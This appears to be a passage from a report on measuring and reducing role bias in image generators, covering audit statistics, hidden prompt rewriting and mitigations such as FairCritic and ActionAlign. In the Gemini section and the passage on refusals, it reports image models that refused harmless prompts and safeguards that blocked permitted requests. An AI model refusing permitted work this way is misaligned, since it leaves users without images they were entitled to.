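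### Pooling can hide a bias or invent one

Opposite skews in different models can cancel out when results are pooled, as they seem to in the emergency audit's gender scores. Pooling can also produce a gap that doesn't exist within any single model, as in this example, where men and women help equally often in each one.

| | Men who help | Women who help |
|---|---|---|
| **Model X** | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
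| **Model Y** | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| **Pooled** | 92 of 140 (66%) | 28 of 60 (47%) |

The pooled gap of 19 points arises because Model X draws more men and shows more helping. Sorting people by how they look, as Tang and colleagues did, allows this error because each model then contributes a different mix of men and women. Scenes can cause the same error if images of fires show more male bystanders and more helping than images of falls. An auditor can avoid the error by comparing men and women within each model and scene before averaging.

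### Error across several settings

An audit that covers several guidance scales needs more pictures still, because each scale is another chance for an extreme result. Rahman and colleagues give a margin for the worst gap found across K scales with N pictures at each:

ε = √(ln(2K/α) / 2N)

The margin holds with probability 1 − α. With 100 pictures at each of five scales and 95% confidence, it is about 16 percentage points either way. The formula assumes nothing about how the scores vary, so it is cautious. By comparison, the ordinary margin for a single share of 50% measured on 100 pictures is about 10 points.

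They then compare the interval with a tolerance fixed in advance, such as 10 points. The fairness criterion is "supported" if the interval lies entirely within the tolerance, "violated" if it lies entirely beyond it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. With a tolerance of 10 points, 100 pictures per scale could never support fairness, even if the measured gap were zero. Supporting it would take at least 265 pictures per scale, and narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 1,060.

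Rahman and colleagues avoided most of that computation by training a small model to predict how masculine a finished picture would look, which was about 19 times faster than generating the picture. Even with 1,000 predictions per setting, the result for "scientist" on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was inconclusive, with the worst gap between 7 and 17 points. That range accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the predictions. In one of 24 test settings, the predicted scores differed from the real ones by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly as much as the tolerance.

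The same three verdicts would also work for role audits, which often report any gap as bias, or a small one as fairness. Reporting the result for dark-skinned rescuers as inconclusive is more useful than giving a percentage based on 27 people.

### Equal shares, arrests or the news

Auditors can't determine which distribution counts as unbiased by generating more pictures. Baker and colleagues cite several official figures for the share of wrongdoers who are men. The table compares each figure with a hypothetical model that draws 85% of its robbers as men.

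| Reference | Men's share | Model's excess of men, in points |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal shares** | 50% | 35 |
| **All US arrests, 2019** | 72.5% | 12.5 |
| **US arrests for aggravated assault, 2019** | 76.5% | 8.5 |
| **US arrests for robbery, 2019** | 84.2% | 0.8 |
| **Homicide suspects in 50 countries, 2018–2021** | 91% | −6 |

For a prompt about an American robbery, the figure for robbery arrests is the closest match, although arrest figures, like prison figures, depend on policing. An auditor who picked the reference figure after seeing the pictures could get almost any answer.

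News coverage is another candidate, since it may resemble what models learned from. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Racial and Gender Bias* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to identify the victims and perpetrators in New York Times and Fox News articles from 2012 to 2022. In articles with Black victims, the perpetrators were white in 92% of cases at the Times and 76% at Fox. In Fox articles with white victims, the perpetrators were Middle Eastern in half of cases. These figures reflect what editors found newsworthy, such as the killing of George Floyd and terrorist attacks. GPT-4's labels are also imperfect, matching the majority of human coders on 71% of victims and 79% of perpetrators.

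Ibrahim and colleagues also cite earlier studies which found that local news overrepresented people of colour as criminals and white people as victims, compared with crime reports. A model's images could therefore match one kind of news but not another. News is a reasonable benchmark for investigating where a skew came from, but a poor one for deciding whether the skew is acceptable.

For roles, the most useful reference often needs no outside statistics. As with the four characters in *Casting criminals*, a man and a woman who are equally plausible helpers should each help about half the time. This comparison holds constant how often each group appears. For blank prompts, the matched calm scene provides a similar control by showing whom the model draws in the same place when nobody needs help. Official statistics are still better for judging who appears in a real occupation or legal status,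 and for actions where groups are known to differ, such as rescues that need physical strength.

### Checks for a role-level audit

1. **State the claim before generating anything.** The auditor should specify whether the claim concerns who fills a role or how often each group fills it, along with the reference distribution and the largest acceptable gap.
2. **Put both groups in the scene and leave the action open.** The prompts should alternate which group comes first and who stands on which side. About 200 independent pictures give an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 split.
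3. **Generate the comparison pictures.** These include each person alone, the same place with nothing wrong and, for a reversal prompt, the usual casting.
4. **Account for every request.** The report should list refusals, missing people and unclear roles separately for each group.
5. **Check the labels against people.** Several hundred pictures should have human labels for identity, position and action, with agreement broken down by group.
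6. **Swap the faces in a sample.** Labels for visible actions should stay the same.
7. **Compare groups within each model and scene, then pool.** Every rate needs a count and a margin that allows for several pictures from the same prompt.
8. **Repeat the test with other wordings and guidance scales.** For a commercial service, the auditor should also record the model version and the date, since its settings may change without notice.

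## Which mitigations change roles and which change only appearance

A company that wants its image generator to cast people more evenly can change the prompt, the numbers the text encoder makes from it, or the model itself. Most tests of these methods count who appears. Only three of the six methods in the table have any measurement of who holds which position or who helps.

| Method | What it alters | What its tests measured |
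|---|---|---|
| **Hidden prompt rewriting** | The prompt, before generation | Who appears |
| **Ethical instruction** | One sentence in the prompt | Who gets which job, and how often each gender helps |
| **FairCritic** | The prompt, after a review of the first pictures | Who gets which job |
| **ActionAlign** | One trained token added to the prompt | How, and how often, each gender helps |
| **Text Embedding Steering** | The encoded prompt, during generation | Who appears |
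| **T-HITL** | The model, through further training | Whether people merge with animals or food |

### Words the user doesn't see

An image service can have a language model rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it. Someone who types "a doctor" might get a picture made from "an Indian woman doctor in her fifties" without seeing the added words.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, from October 2023, says that without correction, DALL-E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, female and young, and could draw much the same picture each time it received the same vague prompt. OpenAI therefore had ChatGPT add detail to vague prompts. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* prints what appear to be the instructions. OpenAI had not confirmed them, but ChatGPT gave the same text to different accounts. The instructions told ChatGPT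 to specify a descent and a gender for each person, and to avoid giving everyone in an occupation the same gender or race. For groups of more than three people, ChatGPT could simply write "diverse".

Rewriting of this kind could change roles, because it attaches a group to a particular figure. When ChatGPT expands "a rescuer pulls someone from a river", it has to assign a gender to both the rescuer and the person rescued. But the language model may have its own stereotypes, as ChatGPT did when it picked the criminals in *Casting criminals*. The rewriting might have contributed to the skew in Wan and Chang's pairs, if it was active in their test. A prompt rewritten to balance a CEO and an assistant could specify one man and one woman, but make the man the CEO.

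The image model can also fail to follow the rewritten prompt. Suppose half the rewritten prompts describe a woman rescuing a man and half describe a man rescuing a woman. The model follows the prompt 95% of the time when the rescuer is a man but only 60% of the time when the rescuer is a woman, and it swaps the roles whenever it fails. Women will then make up about 33% of the rescuers (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05). An audit that only counts men and women will still find perfect balance, because every picture contains one of each.

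Words describing one person in a prompt can also change how another person looks. In OpenAI's example, a woman plays the violin beside a man with a guitar. When the prompt described the man as Asian, the violinist also looked Asian, but the word "African" did not have this effect. Adding a race can also shift the gender mix, as *BiasIG* found with tennis players.

OpenAI scored several versions of the system on how well the rewritten prompts met the company's goals. The untuned version scored 60.8 and the launched version scored 64.0. A version that used a second language model to rewrite the prompt again scored 77.1, but OpenAI chose the simpler one after weighing speed and user experience. The company says the scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

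By March 2025 OpenAI had built an image generator into its GPT-4o model. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares this generator with DALL-E 3 on prompts that didn't specify people's demographic groups, such as "a doctor" or "three construction workers".

| | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| **Men, one-person prompts** | 86% | 79% |
| **Men, group prompts** | 61% | 56% |
| **White people, one-person prompts** | 90% | 67% |
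| **White people, group prompts** | 81% | 64% |

The new generator is less skewed in every row, but its shares are still far from equal. The 86% share of men for DALL-E 3 is surprising, because the 2023 card described the model's uncorrected default as female, and Wan and Chang's portraits showed mostly women. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that the prompts differed, so a single figure for a model's gender default is hard to trust.

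None of this measures roles. Three construction workers all have the same role, so a prompt for such a group can't show who helps whom. OpenAI planned to reduce the remaining skew by adding more diverse examples to a later stage of training, which also concerns who appears.

OpenAI's more recent documents contain less about representation. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, describe several layers of refusals and blocking but report no demographic results. The September card has a test category for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, but it reports only the share of pictures that broke OpenAI's rules and got through, not which groups the wrongdoers belonged to. Neither card shows whether OpenAI still adds demographic words to prompts.

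### Gemini's Nazi-era soldiers

Google launched an image feature in its Gemini app in early February 2024. Within weeks, users were sharing pictures that inaccurately put people of colour into historical scenes. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers, Black Vikings and apparent refusals to draw white people. On 22 February, Morris's *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024) reported that Google had paused the feature after critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke".

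A day later, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning failed to allow for prompts that clearly should not produce a range. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan said that users who ask for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or for people in a particular historical setting should get exactly what they ask for.

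It is unclear from the explanation whether the tuning rewrote prompts, changed the model or did both, so the episode isn't proof that hidden rewriting fails. Rewriting prompts without regard to context could, however, produce the same pictures.

The soldiers drew more anger than a diverse set of football players would have, partly because of their role. They served a regime that persecuted people on racial grounds, so a picture of a Black Nazi soldier casts someone from a group the regime treated as inferior as a wrongdoer. A correction based only on who appears can't account for this, because it treats soldiers of 1943 like any other group of people who all look alike.

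Google said it would substantially improve the feature and test it extensively before letting it generate images of people again. The complaint then was that the feature showed diversity in historical scenes where it was inaccurate. When the Guardian reported on Nano Banana Pro's images of white volunteers in December 2025, the complaint was that the images lacked diversity with no historical reason for it.

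### Should a generator diversify wrongdoers?

OpenAI now runs an automated test for errors like Gemini's. It uses prompts such as "the founding fathers" and checks whether the people in the images have the expected attributes. GPT-4o's generator scored 97%, against 92% for DALL-E 3. The test covers only prompts that don't specify a group. If a user does specify one, for example by asking for a Black Founding Father, OpenAI expects the model to comply even when the result is historically inaccurate.

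This rule settles how to draw a Nazi soldier but not "a burglar", where the prompt names neither a group nor a period. Drawing each group equally often would keep any one group from becoming the usual face of crime, but users don't see how often each group is drawn. If a council generates one picture for a leaflet about burglary and the burglar has dark skin, residents will see the old stereotype, however varied the next hundred burglars would have been.

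A developer could avoid that complaint by having the model draw every burglar as white. But if a robbery scene then has one white man and one Black man, the Black man is always the victim. The instructions that The Decoder published don't resolve this. They call for unbiased choices wherever bias has traditionally been a problem, with occupations as the example, and they also forbid offensive imagery. A language model that follows both might vary the burglars' race or might make them all white to avoid causing offense.

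User intent is a good guide when the user has a particular image in mind. A crime novelist who describes a character, for example, needs the picture to match. OpenAI has moved towards giving users this freedom. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, Joanne Jang, who oversees model behaviour at the company, argued that its employees shouldn't decide what people may create. But the same freedom also serves someone who wants two hundred pictures of immigrants stealing. The harm comes from the set as a whole, since each picture could pass as an illustration for a novel.

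Refusal stops that user but also blocks some permitted requests from others. OpenAI measured this trade-off across all its safety rules, using prompts from human testers who were trying to get around them. Adding refusals by the chat model to the other safeguards raised the share of safe outcomes from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share of permitted requests that went through from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts that resembled ordinary use, that second share fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. These figures aren't specific to pictures of wrongdoers. Refusal rates can also differ between kinds of request, as they did in Datta and colleagues' early test.

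The four principles suit different prompts, so they conflict less than they appear to in public debate. A model can follow an explicit description, keep to history when the prompt names a historical group, and refuse when someone is plainly building a case against a group. For the remaining prompts, such as "a burglar" or "one man robs another", equal casting is easier to defend than defaulting to white people or matching the prison population, since nothing in the prompt indicates which group the culprit belongs to.

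### Asking the model to be fair

An easier remedy is to add an ethical instruction to the prompt. This approach is called EntiGen, after an earlier project that tested such instructions. Wan and Chang adapted it for their Paired Stereotype Test by adding to each prompt a statement that all individuals can hold either job "irrespective of their gender".

In the test of power in organisations, the Stereotype Score fell from 18.98 to −11.12, which means the share of people who fit the stereotype of a male boss and a female subordinate fell from about 59% to 44%. Wan and Chang call this overshooting because the skew reversed.

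The 30-point fall in the score is too large to be chance, but the overshoot to −11.12 may be chance. The original test used 216 pictures. If the second run used as many, and nearly every picture showed one man and one woman, the standard error of the score would be about 6.8 points. The second score would then be only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, and a model with no preference would score at least that far from zero about one time in ten.

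The same sentence was too weak for occupations. Wan and Chang tried it on the five most biased jobs from each list, and the score fell from 92.00 to 26.00. About 63% of the people still fit the stereotype, compared with 96% before. Because they had picked the most skewed jobs, a repeat without the sentence would probably also have scored a little below 92. The sentence is hard to use as a general correction because it does too little for a sheriff and a secretary, possibly does too much for a manager and an assistant, and can't be adjusted in strength.

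### FairCritic's second look

Wan and Chang then developed FairCritic, which revises a prompt based on the images it produces. DALL-E 3 first generates several images for a prompt. A critic, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, checks them together for bias. If it finds any, it writes advice, such as to include more "role diversity", which the program adds to the prompt before DALL-E 3 draws again. The loop could run many times, but the team ran it at most once to save computing power.

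| | Score before | Score after | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All occupations** | 47.38 | 2.00 | 49% | 52% |
| Male-stereotyped jobs | 49.74 | −1.38 | 25% | 51% |
| Female-stereotyped jobs | 45.00 | 5.38 | 73% | 53% |
| **All positions of power** | 18.98 | 5.09 | 49% | 53% |
| Senior positions | 20.38 | −1.96 | 40% | 51% |
| Junior positions | 17.60 | 11.40 | 59% | 56% |

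FairCritic changed which jobs women had but hardly changed their share of all the people, because that was already close to half. A count of people would therefore have missed the change. FairCritic worked better on senior roles than on junior ones, where it removed only about a third of the skew. The shares of women are calculated from the scores.

An overall score can be near zero even when a model is heavily biased. If a model drew only men, the male-stereotyped jobs would score 100 and the female-stereotyped jobs −100, for an average of zero. FairCritic's separate scores for the two lists rule this out, but scores can also cancel within a list. If half the male-stereotyped jobs, such as sheriff, were always drawn as men and the other half, such as physician, always as women, that list would still score zero. Averages for 20 jobs can't show whether the critic balanced each job or replaced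 some stereotypes with their opposites.

The method also needs several pictures to detect a skew, so it is slow for someone who wants only one. It is unclear whether it would work for moral roles, though the critic could check "who is rescuing whom" as easily as who is the manager, if it interprets the scene correctly.

### Training one token to change behaviour

ActionAlign, the method that Tang and colleagues developed alongside their emergency audit, is the only one here aimed directly at helping. It trains a token, which works like an invented word with its own list of numbers in the encoded prompt. ActionAlign searches for numbers that make the model depict men and women acting more alike. The training has five steps:

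1. From the audit's labelled pictures, keep those in which the nearest bystander is clearly a man or a woman.
2. For each scenario, such as the riverside drowning, calculate how often men and women perform each action. Merge similar actions and drop rare ones.
3. Average the two rates to get a shared target. If 40% of the men and 20% of the women reach out to the swimmer, the target is 30%.
4. Select pictures of men and pictures of women so that each set matches the targets as closely as possible.
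5. Pair every selected picture with the scenario's prompt, without any mention of gender, plus the new token. Train on these pairs in the usual way, but adjust only the token's numbers and leave the rest of the model frozen.

The selected pictures link the token to scenes in which a bystander's gender is only weakly related to what the bystander does. The team added the token to prompts that did specify a gender and compared the results with those from the original prompts and from an EntiGen-style instruction. They generated 50 pictures per scenario for each of the three versions.

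| | FLUX.1-dev, ethical instruction | FLUX.1-dev, ActionAlign | Qwen-Image-2512, ethical instruction | Qwen-Image-2512, ActionAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cut in help bias score** | 26.75% | 78.14% | 4.80% | 15.90% |
| **Cut in action difference** | 7.51% | 18.93% | 6.27% | 23.15% |
| **Change in image quality** | −5.33% | −0.60% | −0.98% | +0.15% |

ActionAlign beat the ethical instruction on every measure. But these cuts are relative, and the gaps were small to begin with. In the main audit, the gender help score was 6.12 for FLUX.1-dev and 5.58 for Qwen-Image-2512. The cuts would lower those scores to about 1.3 and 4.7. If men and women help in about 60% of cases on average, the gender gap would shrink from roughly 15 percentage points to 3 on FLUX.1-dev, and from 13 to 11 on Qwen-Image-2512. These are estimates, because the cuts come from a separate set of pictures whose starting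 scores may have differed.

Chance is a problem here too. If half of the 300 pictures per version showed women, and the team pooled the six scenarios, a model with no gender gap would still score about 1.9 on average. FLUX.1-dev's final score is therefore as good as such a test could be expected to show. But its improvement is only about 1.4 standard errors, and Qwen-Image-2512's is too small to distinguish from noise. Reusing the same random seeds for each version would make the comparison more precise.

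The help score would also fall if the images showed men helping less often. This is a real possibility because the target is the average of the two rates, so the men's set has to contain less reaching out than before. The published comparison gives only changes in the scores, so readers can't tell whether women now help more or men help less. Both would count as equal, but a charity choosing pictures for a first-aid course would care about the difference.

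Tang and colleagues tested only gender, on two open models and the six scenarios from their audit. Each token is specific to one scenario, so a new one, such as a mountain rescue, would need another set of labelled pictures and another round of training. Users generally can't add their own tokens to commercial services such as Seedream-5, which had by far the largest gender gap in helping. The tokens also aren't designed to change who appears, so most of the people in danger would probably still be men.

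### Balancing faces during generation

Most published corrections balance who appears rather than who plays which role. In *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, Kim, Kim and Baik (2026) tested a recent example, Text Embedding Steering, on portraits of people in six jobs. This method leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the encoded prompt while each picture is being generated.

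The program first makes a quick, rough preview for every random seed. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a sentence, rates how male or female each preview looks. The program ranks the previews and assigns half of the seeds to "male" and half to "female". During the real generation, it repeatedly estimates what the finished picture will look like and asks CLIP to compare the estimate with two descriptions, "a male person" and "a female person". If s₁ is the similarity to the assigned description and s₂ the similarity to the other, it tries to reduce

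L = −log( exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ)) )

where τ is a constant that controls how strongly the difference counts. L is small when the picture looks more like the assigned gender. Two further terms keep the picture close to the original prompt and limit how far the encoding can move. In a run of 40 steps, the main adjustments take place between steps 4 and 19, early enough to affect the person's overall form but late enough for CLIP to recognise something.

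On Stable Diffusion 2.1, a 2022 model, the method reduced the measure of imbalance from 0.85 to 0.26 for gender and from 0.63 to 0.15 for race, where zero means equal frequencies. In the same test, an EntiGen-style instruction reduced it to 0.42 for gender but only to 0.55 for race. The method took 37 seconds per picture instead of 3. It can also target other distributions, such as official employment figures.

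These results concern portraits of one person. They may not carry over to roles, because the formula uses CLIP to compare the whole picture with "a female person", and a woman anywhere in the picture can match that description. The term that keeps the picture close to the original prompt doesn't help either, because "one person rescues another" fits equally well whether the woman is the rescuer or the person rescued.

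Suppose a model draws 100 rescues, 60 of a man rescuing a man and 40 of a man rescuing a woman. Women are 20% of the people and none of the rescuers. A correction that increases the number of women could turn every remaining male victim into a woman. The images would then be balanced by appearance, with equal numbers of men and women, but all the rescuers would still be men and all the victims would now be women. The share of men who are rescuers would rise from 62.5% to 100%.

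Nobody has tested whether Text Embedding Steering changes who is cast in which role. A version for roles could replace its descriptions with "a woman rescuing a man" and the reverse, but it would depend on CLIP to distinguish who is rescuing whom. Abtahi and Maksud found that several newer models often fail at this kind of comparison between a picture and a sentence. Kim, Kim and Baik themselves describe Text Embedding Steering as a way to reach a chosen demographic distribution, not as a complete solution to unfairness. StayFair, which keeps the gender mix steadier across guidance scales, has likewise been tested on people shown alone.

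### Fine-tuning on pictures that people have checked

An earlier approach from Meta changed the model itself. In *T-HITL Effectively Addresses Problematic Associations in Image Generation*, Epstein, Chen and colleagues (2024) targeted links between a group and an old insult. Their taxonomy includes associations that cast a group as wrongdoers, such as Black people with crime, Latinos with drug dealing and Muslims with terrorism. It also includes portrayals of a group as needing charity, which is close to casting its members as dependents.

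In T-HITL ("twice-human-in-the-loop"), a language model writes many detailed prompts that describe, for instance, a woman and an animal with distinct clothes, colours and activities. An image model draws 10 to 15 pictures for each prompt. In the first round, people reject pictures that blend the two figures or leave one out. In the second, they keep only those that look good, because training on generated pictures can otherwise make a model's output uglier. The team then shortens the prompts and trains the image model further on the remaining pictures.

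The three reported tests used the prompts "a woman with a hippopotamus", "a person using a wheelchair and a vegetable" and "an aromantic person and a sheep", none of which involves a villain. Before training, a research version of Meta's Emu model blended the person with the animal or vegetable, or left one of them out, in 25%, 50% and 100% of pictures respectively. After training, it did so in none. The paper doesn't give the number of pictures behind these rates, but all are multiples of 25%, as they would be with only four pictures per prompt.

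A model keeps a woman and a hippopotamus distinct mainly by attaching features to the right figure. The same skill would help it depict a Black doctor and a white child, so T-HITL might reduce failures caused by misbinding. ReBind, which also used filtered pictures, reduced role errors in chase scenes but made little difference in scenes of care.

Villainizing associations are harder to filter in this way. A reviewer can see that a woman has a hippopotamus's ears, but a picture of a Black burglar isn't wrong in itself. The bias is visible only across a set of pictures, for example when 80 of 100 burglars are Black. If reviewers rejected every picture of a Black burglar, the model would learn that burglars are never Black. A version of T-HITL for wrongdoers would have to select whole sets of pictures, as ActionAlign does, in which each group appears equally often as burglar and as householder.
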